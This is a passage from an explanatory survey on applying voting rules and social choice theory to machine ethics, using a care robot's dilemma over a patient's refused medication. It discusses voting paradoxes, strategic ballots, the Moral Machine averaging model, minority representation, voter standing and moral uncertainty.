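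| Option | First voter | Second voter | Total | Total after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind after lunch | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Remind mid-afternoon | 3 | 1 | 4 | deleted |
| Remind in the evening | 2 | 0 | 2 | deleted |
| Notify by phone | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Notify by message | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The reminder after lunch wins by six points to five. If the robot is due to recharge all afternoon and evening, the software drops the two later reminders, neither of which would have won. The phone call then beats the reminder after lunch by three points to two. The result under Copeland also reverses. The voters split evenly between reminders and notifications, so both rules favour whichever kind of action has more versions on the list.

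Plurality and the runoff fail on the nine ballots of the previous section because removing a losing option can change the winner. Plurality picks A, but if R drops out, N beats A by five to four. The runoff picks R, but if A drops out, N beats R by six to three. Copeland and Kemeny pick N, the Condorcet winner, and removing losers cannot change that because N still beats every remaining option.

When majorities form a cycle, no rule that follows the majority between two options can guarantee that deleting a losing option leaves the winner unchanged. Suppose A beats N, N beats R and R beats A. If the rule picks A, deleting N makes R the winner, and the same problem arises if the rule picks N or R. This is a practical form of Arrow's problem. Approval voting avoids it if voters' approvals stay fixed, but a voter who approved N only because it was better than R may withdraw her approval once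 R is gone.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in practice. In 95% of Delemazure's small votes, the result under Ranked Pairs stayed the same whichever losing statement was deleted. The figure was 90% for instant runoff, 78% for Borda and 74% for plurality. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, Ranked Pairs passed the same test in 98% and plurality in only 68%.

Instability is a greater risk for a robot than for a parliament because the robot's options change from case to case. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that an unstable system could make glaringly inconsistent choices, but they prove that the Borda and Copeland rules are stable for the models of voters' preferences they consider.

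### Ethical principles under the same test

Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a paper at the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), test ethical principles in a similar way. There are no ballots. A principle takes the list of plans open to a robot and returns the permissible ones, so a designer can change the list and see whether the verdicts change sensibly. They formalise five principles:

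- Utilitarianism permits the plans with the best final outcome.
- Hedonism, as they define it, permits any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start.
- No New Harm forbids causing a harm unless every available plan would result in it.
- Remove Harm forbids leaving an existing harm in place unless every available plan would leave it.
- Harm Avoidance combines the two harm rules and forbids any avoidable harm, new or old.

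Limarga and colleagues check these principles against eight properties from ethics and seven from social choice theory. One of the ethical properties is that two plans with the same consequences must get the same verdict, and all five principles satisfy it. One of the social choice properties is the same condition as stability, and all five satisfy that too. Utilitarianism satisfies it because a plan's goodness does not depend on which other plans are on the list, whereas Borda can fail it because a plan's Borda points do depend on the other plans.

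Only utilitarianism always permits at least one plan. In the running example, a robot finds a building on fire with people inside. If it evacuates them first, the fire damages the building further, and if it fights the fire first, people get hurt. When damage to the building and injury to people count equally as harms, Harm Avoidance permits no plan. Hedonism permits none either, since nobody was hurt at the start and no plan improves on that.

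The three harm principles also fail a property named after the control theorist Mark Aizerman, which requires that removing forbidden plans not make another forbidden plan permissible. Suppose the care robot can only accept the refusal, which risks a stroke, or notify the clinician, which breaks a confidence. Harm Avoidance forbids both, because each harm can be avoided by taking the other action. If the robot cannot accept the refusal, breaking the confidence becomes unavoidable and the principle permits notifying the clinician. This is defensible, since an agent with one option cannot do better. But a designer who uses such a principle to screen options before a vote must decide what the system should do when every option is forbidden.

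Limarga and colleagues similarly argue that the comparison is limited, because an election can usually produce a winner, whereas every plan in an ethical dilemma may violate the principle.

### Giving the winner more support

Extra support for the winner should never make it lose. A rule that guarantees this is called monotonic, and the runoff is not monotonic. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the robot's options, six voters rank A > N > R, five rank R > A > N, four rank N > R > A and two rank N > A > R. A and N have six first places each and R has five, so R is eliminated. Its supporters prefer A to N, so A wins by eleven votes to six.

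Now the last two voters decide that accepting the refusal is best and move A to the top. A has eight first places, R has five and N has four, so N drops out. N's four remaining supporters prefer R to A, so R wins by nine votes to eight. The robot starts reminding the patient because two more voters ranked accepting her refusal first.

The two voters took their support from N, which A could beat in the final, so R reached the final instead and beat A. Raising an option cannot make it lose in this way under plurality, Borda, Copeland or approval, because moving it up on a ballot cannot lower its score or raise a rival's. The same is true of Kemeny, because when a voter moves A above R, every ranking with A on top has one fewer disagreement with the ballots, and no other ranking's total falls by more than one.

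Instant runoff passes the clone test but, like the two-round version, fails monotonicity. Felsenthal (2010), writing before Britain's referendum on adopting it for parliamentary elections, called instant runoff "highly paradoxical". Schulze's rule passes both tests. For a robot whose voters are models of people, monotonicity matters whenever the models are updated. Under a rule that fails the test, the robot could reverse its last decision because a family's new answers favour that decision more strongly, and this explanation would not reassure the family.

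### Adding voters

Voters should not get a worse result by taking part. Suppose three voters rank A > N > R, four rank N > R > A and five rank R > A > N. In a runoff, A has the fewest first places and drops out, and N beats R by seven to five. Two relatives who also rank A > N > R then add their ballots. A now has five first places, R has five and N has four. N drops out and R beats A by nine to five, so by voting the relatives get their last choice instead of their second.

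Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described this "no-show paradox" in 1983 using an electorate of 1,608 voters. They also split the same voters into districts of 588 and 1,020. One option won the runoff in both districts, but another won when they pooled the ballots. Two hospital wards could in principle both favour accepting a refusal while the hospital as a whole favours a report.

Plurality, approval and Borda avoid both problems because they add up points. A new ballot never gives an option more points than it gives to another option the voter prefers, and an option with the most points in each ward also has the most in total. Condorcet methods are vulnerable. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four options and enough voters (25 in his proof), under every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting.

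| Rule | Copy added | Losers deleted | Winner gains support | Voters join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Two-round runoff | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Instant runoff | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval, if voters' marks stay fixed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Borda | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Copeland, Kemeny | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
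| Ranked Pairs, Schulze | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

In the table, "fails" means that some set of ballots produces the failure, so the table does not show how common each failure is. Approval avoids failure only if its condition holds. People who judge each action as permissible or not may meet that condition, but people who compare actions with each other will not. For a robot with a changing, machine-written list of options and a fixed panel of voters, the first two columns matter most. Ranked Pairs is a reasonable choice for such a robot because it fails in the second column only when there is a tie or a cycle, and in the last column only when the electorate changes.

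### Insincere ballots

The tests so far assume that ballots are sincere. Suppose three relatives rank A > N > R and two nurses rank N > A > R. Under Borda, A wins by eight points to seven. If the nurses falsely put A last, N still has seven points but A falls to six, so the robot notifies the clinician. If the relatives retaliate by putting N last, A wins with six points, but R, which all five people consider the worst option, gets five and N only four.

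Other rules reward different kinds of insincere voting. On the nine ballots of the previous section, plurality picks A, but N's two supporters can prevent this by voting for R. The runoff picks R, the last choice of A's four supporters. If two of A's supporters put N first, N reaches the final and beats R by six to three. Copeland picks N, but R's three supporters can create a majority cycle by moving N to the bottom of their ballots. The result is a three-way tie, which a coin toss might settle in favour of R or of A, their last choice. Under Kemeny, the same change makes A win.

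Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking under any rule that meets four conditions. The rule picks a single winner from the rankings, accepts every combination of rankings, allows at least three different options to win depending on the ballots, and does not let one voter dictate the result.

The theorem does not show how often such cases occur or whether voters can recognise them. The nurses needed to know roughly how the relatives would vote. This is easy in a group of five who have talked, but much harder for people who answer general questions years before a robot applies their answers. Voters have no reason to lie if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a known scale and the robot picks the median voter's favourite, because a lie can only push the result away from the voter's own favourite or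 leave it unchanged.

Another escape is random dictatorship, in which the robot draws one ballot at random and takes its first choice. Lying cannot help a voter, because her ballot matters only if the robot draws it, and then she gets what she asked for. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, this is essentially the only rule that gives voters no reason to lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other, though voters may have unequal chances of being drawn. The method also does well on some of the earlier tests. For example, splitting N in two does not change the overall probability that the robot notifies somebody.

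The random draw is a serious drawback for ethical choices. On the nine ballots, the robot accepts the refusal with probability 4/9, reminds the patient with probability 3/9 and notifies the clinician (N), the Condorcet winner, with probability only 2/9. Two patients in identical situations may get different treatment only because of the draw. If one voter in a hundred favours something cruel, the robot does it with probability 1/100. A hospital could remove cruel options beforehand, but it would then be making much of the ethical decision before the vote.

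### Manipulation outside the ballot

False ballots are only one way to corrupt a vote. Whoever controls the order of comparisons may have more power than any voter. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- phone > message > R > A
- A > phone > message > R
- R > A > phone > message

The software first compares A with the phone call, and A wins. R then beats A, and the message beats R. The message is therefore chosen, even though all three voters prefer the phone call to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this example to show how a chairman can influence the result by choosing the questions.

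Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys a wider range of ways to manipulate a system that follows society's values. He separates three decisions behind any such system: whose values count ("standing"), how the system finds out what those values are ("measurement") and how it combines them ("aggregation"). Designers can bias standing by counting only their allies, measurement by asking loaded questions and aggregation by weighting groups as gerrymandering does. Outsiders can hack the system or pressure its designers.

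Some of these choices are hard to detect because more than one answer can be defended. A designer who has seen the nine ballots can make any of the three options win by picking the right rule, and can then defend that rule on principle. Baum worries that designers may pick an ethically defensible method for a reason that can't be justified. Choosing the rule before anyone sees the ballots helps prevent this, though a designer who can guess the ballots still has an advantage.

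Manipulation can also continue after the design is fixed. People can change which voters exist or what they believe, and Baum's examples range from advertising to forced assimilation and genocide. If AI systems ever count as voters, their owners could win by copying them. In the nine-ballot example, adding two copies of a system that ranks A > N > R would be enough for A to beat both N and R by six to five. A single cyberattack could also change the values of every copy.

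Baum's evidence comes mostly from human politics because, he notes, few AI systems of this kind existed when he wrote, and researchers ran most of those. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts the result towards what the actor wants, including a good argument or the campaign for women's suffrage. He chose this breadth because he wants designers to distinguish good influence from bad. He argues that they cannot settle that distinction by a vote, because the answer determines whose values are counted and how. They need an ethical standard from somewhere else, or a system that does not rest on society's combined values.

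## Polling people and voting on their behalf

When a robot acts on predictions of how people would vote, errors in those predictions can matter more than the choice of voting rule, which hardly matters in the best-known system of this kind.

### From comparisons to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed and who cannot avoid killing someone. It collects comparisons from people, fits a set of weights to each person's answers, averages the weights, and uses the average to choose when a dilemma arises.

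The comparisons came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two possible outcomes of an accident and asks which they prefer. In one pair, the car can sacrifice either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers, who include a male executive, two elderly people and a girl. A session contains 13 pairs. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

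The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, called features. They record whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, whether it is crossing legally, how many members it has of each of 20 types (such as pregnant woman, male athlete or dog), and how many it has in total.

The second step gives each voter a list of weights, β, with one weight per feature. An option with features x has an average utility of β · x for her, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Her utility on any one occasion varies randomly around that average, with a normal distribution of variance 1/2. The difference between two options then has a variance of 1, so the probability that she prefers x to z is

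P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Statisticians call this a probit model.

Suppose the care robot uses two features, disclosure (1 if someone else learns of the refusal) and risk (1 if the patient's risk of a stroke rises). One voter has a weight of −1 on disclosure and −2 on risk. For her, accepting the refusal has a utility of −2 and notifying the clinician has a utility of −1. The difference is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so under the model she chooses notifying the clinician 84% of the time.

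The designer doesn't know the weights in advance and has to find the ones that make the voter's actual answers most probable. If she chose xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, the program maximises the log-likelihood

L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β · (xⱼ − zⱼ)).

This function is concave, so it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, and a computer can fit millions of voters.

A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. The third step therefore replaces them with one, by averaging the weights of all n voters:

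β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ) / n.

Ideally, the single model would reproduce the average of everyone's predicted ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they matched average utilities instead. For an option x, they measure the mismatch as a constant plus (β̄ · x − β · x)², which is smallest for every option when β equals β̄.

In the last step, the car calculates β̄ · x for each available option and chooses the option with the highest score. If a second voter has weights of −3 on disclosure and −1 on risk, the two voters' average weights are −2 on disclosure and −1.5 on risk. A then scores −1.5 and N scores −2, so the robot accepts the refusal.

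### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. Each test had 20 voters, ten features and five options per case. They ran one Borda count on ballots generated from the true weights and another on ballots from the fitted weights, then checked whether the winners matched. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. With 20 features instead of ten, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

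The real voters gave fewer answers, only 14 each, which cannot determine 23 weights because many different sets of weights fit the same answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 may be too few for accurate models of individuals. They point to later work that predicted people's choices better. It assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that millions of answers inform every model. But this method can misrepresent unusual voters, because it pulls a person's weights towards the general pattern when she has given few answers.

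The test on the Moral Machine data covered 3,000 cases. It compared the option chosen using the averaged weights with the Borda winner from ballots sampled from the individual fitted models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

These percentages measure how well the average approximates a Borda count over the fitted models. They do not measure whether the models vote as the people would, since nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would choose in those cases. They also do not measure whether the choice is morally right. If most visitors undervalued the lives of old people, a system that reproduced their votes perfectly would undervalue them too.

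### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The car never counts votes, and Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to. Their proof relies on a relation they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts it above the other is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. With three options, A swap-dominates N if all of these hold:

- A > N > R is at least as common as N > A > R.
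- A > R > N is at least as common as N > R > A.
- R > A > N is at least as common as R > N > A.

Real ballots may not contain any pair of options that meets this condition. In the nine ballots used earlier to compare voting rules, no option swap-dominates any other.

In the probit model, however, the option with the highest average utility always swap-dominates the rest. Suppose A has average utility a and N has a lower average, b. For any utility values u > v, A getting u and N getting v is e^(2(u − v)(a − b)) times as likely as the reverse. This factor is above 1 whatever the other options' utilities are, so every ranking with A above N is more common than the same ranking with A and N swapped.

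Suppose a voting rule picked N and rejected A on such ballots. Some of the ballots that put A above N are surplus, meaning they have no mirror image to match them. We can swap A and N on each surplus ballot by raising N to just below A and then lowering A to N's old place. Under a monotonic rule, raising a winner cannot turn a loser into a winner, and lowering a loser cannot make it win, so A still loses. But the new ballots are the old ones with A and N swapped throughout, so a neutral rule must pick A, which is a contradiction.

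Thus any monotonic and neutral rule whose result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot selects the option with the highest average utility, either alone or in a tie. Plurality, Borda and Copeland are all such rules. The two-round runoff is not monotonic, so the proof does not cover it, but it would choose the same option, because that option has the most first places and beats every other option head to head.

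This agreement comes from the preference model. After the averaging step, the voting rule in effect receives many ballots from one imaginary voter with weights β̄, each with a little randomness. Her ballots cluster around a single ranking, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

The disagreement among the real voters may still be circular. Suppose three equally large groups have these average utilities:

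| Group | A | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About two thirds of the voters prefer A to N, two thirds prefer N to R, and two thirds prefer R to A. These preferences form a cycle, but the three options tie in the averaged model. If the first group's utilities become 3.3, 0 and −3.3, A wins outright under every rule in the theorem, although two thirds of the voters still prefer R to A. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters by several models instead of one, which would represent such groups separately, but their theorem would no longer apply.

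Fioravanti and colleagues extend the result with two more familiar ways for one option to dominate another. In pairwise majority dominance, at least as many voters prefer the dominant option as prefer the other. In position dominance, the dominant option has at least as many first places as the other, at least as many places in the top two, and so on down the ballot. Swap-dominance implies both, but on ordinary ballots they can conflict. Suppose four of eleven voters rank A > N > R, two rank N > A > R, three rank N > R > A and two rank R > A > N. A beats both N and R by six votes to five, so A dominates by majority. But N has more first places than A (five to four) and more places in the top two (nine to eight), so N dominates by position.

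The conflict disappears if each option's utility is independent and follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal, Poisson, gamma and binomial distributions. Both kinds of dominance then put the options in the same order, so rules as different as Kemeny and Borda agree. The system only has to compare one number per option, and the stability that Noothigattu and colleagues proved for Borda and Copeland extends to many other rules. A designer who justifies a decision by the properties of the voting rule is still relying on the model, because the rule is applied to ballots that the model generated.

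### When the average reverses the vote

Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose N and A differ by one unit on a single feature, how promptly the clinician hears of a missed dose. Sixty per cent of voters give this feature a weight of 1, and forty per cent give it a weight of −3, perhaps because they regard prompt reporting as surveillance. The average weight is −0.6, so averaging favours the option with slower reporting, even though most voters prefer the other.

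A voter in the larger group chooses N with probability Φ(1), or 0.841, and a voter in the smaller group with probability Φ(−3), or 0.001. The expected share for N is

0.6 × 0.841 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.505,

so N narrowly wins a vote. The mean weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, so the averaged model picks A. It also predicts that only 27% of the voters would choose N.

The weights measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care, so the reversal can't be defended by saying that the smaller group cares more. A voter with a weight of −3 would reject N in 999 cases out of 1,000, but she might do so calmly, out of habit. If all of a person's answers on one feature point the same way, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows, so a few uniform answers can produce an enormous weight unless the designer limits it.

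Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a parallel project on kidney exchange, in which Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. Freedman and colleagues gave each type a weight that reflected how often people preferred it, then used the weights to break ties between ways of matching the same number of donors and patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times out of ten, the young patient's weight is nine times as high, but society does not necessarily gain nine times as much from treating her.

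With two options, the average agreed with the vote 98.2% of the time on the Moral Machine data, which suggests that it seldom reverses the vote there. Tests with artificial voters could not have shown such reversals clearly, because the voters' weights all scattered around one common mean. A hospital whose staff and patients fall into two opposed groups should compare the average with the vote among its own voters before relying on the average.

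### Minorities and strategic answers

If every voter's weights form a vector of the same length, no voter gains influence just by being more consistent. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) makes this assumption and examines how a minority fares. It models a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences and a weight vector of length one. The wider the angle between the two vectors, the more often the groups disagree. At a right angle, they disagree on half of all pairs of options.

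Suppose 60% of voters care only about the patient's health and 40% care only about her privacy. Their weights on these two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.6, 0.4). If notifying adds one unit of health and removes one unit of privacy, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the majority gets its way. If it removes two units of privacy instead, it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the minority gets its way. Averaging therefore lets the minority win some cases, whereas it would win none if each case were decided by majority vote.

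The minority still wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the two groups disagree more. The formula that Feffer and colleagues use gives a 40% minority about 37% of the disputed cases when the groups' preferences are at a right angle, meaning they disagree about half of all pairs. If they disagree about five sixths of all pairs, the minority's share falls to about 26%.

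Strategic answers make things worse. In the health and privacy example, the majority can report weights of (0.745, −0.667), as if it disliked privacy. The average becomes 0.6 × (0.745, −0.667) + 0.4 × (0, 1), which is about (0.447, 0). Privacy now has no weight, and the majority wins every dispute. Neither side can do better by changing only its own answers, so the two sets of answers form a Nash equilibrium.

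Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever such an equilibrium exists in fixed answers. With a 40% minority, one exists if the angle between the groups is below about 138 degrees. Above that angle, each group always has a reason to change its answers after seeing the other's.

The table compares the methods for the 40% minority at a right angle.

| Method | Disputes the minority wins |
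|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% |
| Averaging, honest answers | 37% |
| Averaging, strategic answers | 0% |
| Median of the voters' weights on each feature | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% on average |

Taking the median of people's answers on each feature removes their incentive to lie, but the median voter on every feature belongs to the majority. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random, also removes that incentive and gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Its drawback is that it leaves grave choices to chance.

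The strategic result depends on strong assumptions. Feffer and colleagues let people report their weights directly, whereas Moral Machine visitors only compared accidents. They also treat the members of each group as identical. They argue informally that members need not coordinate, provided they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website with a million users hardly knew either, though the staff of one ward might know both.

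### The same dispute again and again

Under averaging, a minority wins some decisions only if the cases vary. A care robot may face almost the same case every morning. If 60% of its voters always prefer A and 40% always prefer N, a majority vote picks A every time, so after 100 mornings A has won 100 decisions and N none. With only two options, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny give the same result. Averaging the voters' weights also gives one side every decision if the features of the case never change.

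A voting rule that takes past decisions into account can share decisions between groups. Before each disputed decision, each group receives credit equal to its share of the voters. The group with more credit then decides and loses one unit of credit.

| Decision | Majority's credit | Minority's credit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Majority |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Minority |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Majority |
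| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Minority |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Majority |

After the fifth decision, both balances return to zero and the pattern repeats. The minority gets its choice in two of every five decisions, the same share it would get on average under random dictatorship, but the result doesn't depend on chance. Rules that take past results into account are called perpetual voting rules.

Such rules can also reward dishonesty. If both groups want the same action when the minority's turn comes, the majority can pretend to disagree, so that the minority uses up its turn on an action it would have got anyway.

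They are better suited to cases like charities competing for donated food, where it is fair for each voter to have its turn. But in the refusal case, the decisions affect patients rather than the voters. A robot that respected refusals on three days and reported them on two would treat identical patients differently so that its voters could share power. And a minority that believes reporting a lucid patient is wrong will not consider two fifths of the decisions a fair share, because it will consider the other three fifths wrong.

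### Whether people's answers hold still

All these methods treat a person's recorded answers as her standing view, though the probit model allows for some variation. A voter who chooses N with probability 0.84 would give two different answers 27% of the time if asked twice. If that variation is random and independent between voters, it largely cancels out in an average over many voters. Noothigattu and colleagues expect the errors of visitors who were poorly informed or answered in haste to cancel out in this way.

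Variation that pushes everyone's answers the same way does not cancel out. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that people have no single consistent set of ethical views for a survey to find, so different survey methods can yield different answers to the same ethical question. His main evidence is a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates in those studies ranged from −6% a year, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Some of the spread came from asking about different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods.

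This evidence concerns how researchers ask questions, not whether a person gives the same answer when asked again. A direct test of consistency would give the same people the same dilemmas weeks apart. A designer could build this test into any poll by repeating a few questions, and could then distinguish voters who waver at random from those who have changed their minds.

People's answers can also conflict with their conduct. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that follows her answers about how people should drive will save energy, and either could be said to follow her true view. Similarly, a nurse may say that patients should decide for themselves and yet report every refusal on her shift. The designer has to choose whether to record what people say or what they do.

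Some writers would set both aside and use the view a person would reach after full reflection. Baum doubts that this is always an improvement. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Even a designer who disagrees with Baum about Benatar's case has to decide how long the reflection lasts, whether people reflect alone or together, and what to do with any remaining contradictions.

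### A poll of people who know the work

A project in Pittsburgh avoided some of these problems by choosing different voters. 412 Food Rescue, a charity, collects surplus food and takes it to organisations such as food pantries. Each donation can go to any of hundreds of recipients. Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI, a framework that lets the people involved design the software that makes this choice. Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine system worked with them.

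The voters were a few dozen people from four groups: donors, recipient organisations, volunteers who transport the food, and the charity's staff. They compared pairs of possible recipients, many making up to 100 comparisons, about seven times the Moral Machine average. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the voters as exceptionally thoughtful and report that models built from these comparisons predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Feffer and colleagues report that the system combined the preferences by Borda count.

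The accuracy figure is useful evidence on how consistent people's answers are, since no model could predict the answers of people who chose at random. Unlike the Moral Machine figures, it shows how often a model agrees with the person it represents, but it does not show whether the food went to the right places.

The averaging step is also less necessary in this setting. With a few dozen voters and minutes to spare, a computer can use each model to rank the recipients and then count the ballots, so a few extreme weights cannot reverse the result. But with hundreds of recipients, many of them alike, near-copies can change the winner under Borda. Feffer and colleagues add that Borda does not necessarily prevent strategic voting either, and these voters had a direct interest in the outcome.

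Anyone polling several groups must also decide how much each group counts. Suppose 20 volunteers and five recipient organisations vote on whether to send food to a distant pantry. The volunteers all oppose the long drive and the recipients all favour it. If every ballot counts once, the volunteers win by 20 to 5. If each group counts equally, each recipient's ballot is worth four of the volunteers' and the result is a tie. If the recipients as a group count for more, because the people they feed go hungry when the system errs, the recipients win. All three schemes are easy to defend, and the votes cannot show which is right.

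### Who has standing

Baum uses the term "standing" for the question of who gets a vote at all, which comes before the question of how to weight votes. The Moral Machine system gave standing to anyone who visited a website and answered, and this is not the same group as the people who walk near self-driving cars.

Baum uses the speed of such cars to show why it matters whose preferences they learn from. Driving faster saves the passengers time, while driving more slowly saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else. He cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. If the car learns its driving habits only from its passengers, the other people who breathe its exhaust have no influence on how it drives.

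Even a rule that includes all humans leaves hard cases. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and most elections exclude children. A designer might want to leave out people with cruel values, but would then have to define them, and ideas of who counts as mad or unfit have changed greatly over time. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, who tend to discount future people's interests. It is also unclear whether to include animals and, perhaps one day, AI systems. Some of these beings could vote only by proxy, so somebody would have to choose the proxies and decide how to consult them.

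A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to compare options, so her daughter votes for her. The hospital must decide whether that ballot should reflect what the patient would have wanted when well, what seems to make her comfortable now, or what the daughter thinks best. If the daughter also has her own ballot, she in effect votes twice.

A designer cannot leave it to voters to decide who gets a vote, because someone must first decide who votes on that question. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which began in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it. Software told to work out for itself whose values to follow has the same problem, because its answer depends on whose views it consults at the start.

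Baum argues that this undermines two common reasons for polling people. Some designers want to avoid imposing their own ethics, and some would rather not think about ethics at all. Neither group can fully succeed, because choosing the voters, questions and counting method is itself an ethical decision with large effects. A third reason, that crowds are wise, is circular unless the standard of wisdom comes from outside the crowd.

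Baum admits that the first of these reasons still holds in a weaker form. Polling can reduce the influence of a designer's own morality on a system, even if it cannot remove that influence. A hospital that lets patients vote and publishes how it chose them still influences the result, but less than an engineer who sets the weights alone.

### Choosing the features

Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) extend this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, a paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluating the options by the factors that matter morally, assessing which options are permissible, and selecting one of those. A poll combines different people's views, which they call social aggregation. Combining different values, such as privacy and health, into a judgment of one option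 is a separate task, and they argue that a poll only moves this task elsewhere, where it is often hidden.

Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Censoring the post helps to protect children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect children. By their count, censoring has one point in its favour and leaving it up has two. If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, only leaving it up is permissible. If any unfavourable point rules an option out, neither is. The two rules give different results from the same facts because they combine the values differently.

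Even if each voter weighs the values in her own head and reports only a preference, the designer still chooses the features that the system uses to predict votes on new cases. Suppose the care robot records whether a dose was missed and who would find out, but not whether the patient is lucid. It must then predict the same votes for a lucid patient and a confused one, however strongly voters feel about the difference.

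The opposite mistake is to include a feature that should not count. The Moral Machine data record sex, fitness and profession. A voter who thinks a doctor's life is worth no more than anyone else's can ignore profession when she answers, which gives that feature a weight near zero in her model. But her weight is then averaged with everyone else's, so the car still favours or disfavours doctors to some degree. She cannot vote to remove the feature. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the features are contentious and that the list omits the probability and severity of harm.

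Some choices also belong to particular people. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a user who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her own phone to block it. Polling all users to decide what her phone shows would override her on a matter that mainly concerns her. A doctor might also have a veto because of her role. A poll that treats all voters alike cannot account for such claims, so the designer has to decide beforehand which questions go to a vote.

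Baum and Slavkovik ask designers to state and justify these choices and leave them open to challenge and revision, not to give up polling. Their argument is conceptual and does not show that polls lead to worse decisions than a designer's own judgment. A designer who decides without a poll faces the same choices, with less scrutiny. Noothigattu and colleagues regard adding ethical and legal principles as the most important next step, with the vote as a fallback where the principles do not settle a case.

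## Giving ethical theories votes

A designer who wants a robot to follow ethical principles has to decide which ethical theory to take them from. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and she may well remain unsure after reading them. She can instead divide her confidence among several theories and let all of them influence the robot's decisions.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe this kind of doubt as uncertainty about moral matters rather than facts. The designer might know exactly how much a missed pill raises the patient's risk of a stroke but not how much that risk matters compared with the patient's privacy. Her credences in the theories add up to 1. Each theory gives each option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true.

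Suppose she considers two theories for the case of the lucid patient who refuses her pill and asks the robot to tell nobody. Theory U is utilitarian and scores the options by their effect on the patient's health. Theory D is a theory of duties, under which breaking a confidence is a grave wrong. A reminder scores highly on both theories because it often gets the patient to take the pill and breaks no confidence.

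| Theory | Credence | Accept (A) | Notify (N) | Remind (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

MacAskill and colleagues use a form of maximising expected choiceworthiness as their default method. It treats moral doubt like doubt about the weather, with credences in place of probabilities.

- A: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40
- N: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- R: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 80 = 32.48

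The robot accepts the refusal.

Some philosophers reject this approach because, they say, if D is true, then reporting the patient is wrong, whatever credence anyone gave to U. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill concedes that many or even most philosophers see no sense of "ought" that takes such uncertainty into account, and calls their position silly. The book has a better reply. If every theory you find credible forbids one option and permits another, there is something to be said against choosing the forbidden one, even if it later turns out to have been right. A robot's designer also has a more practical reason to take the uncertainty into account, since she has to program the robot to do something.

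### The missing common scale

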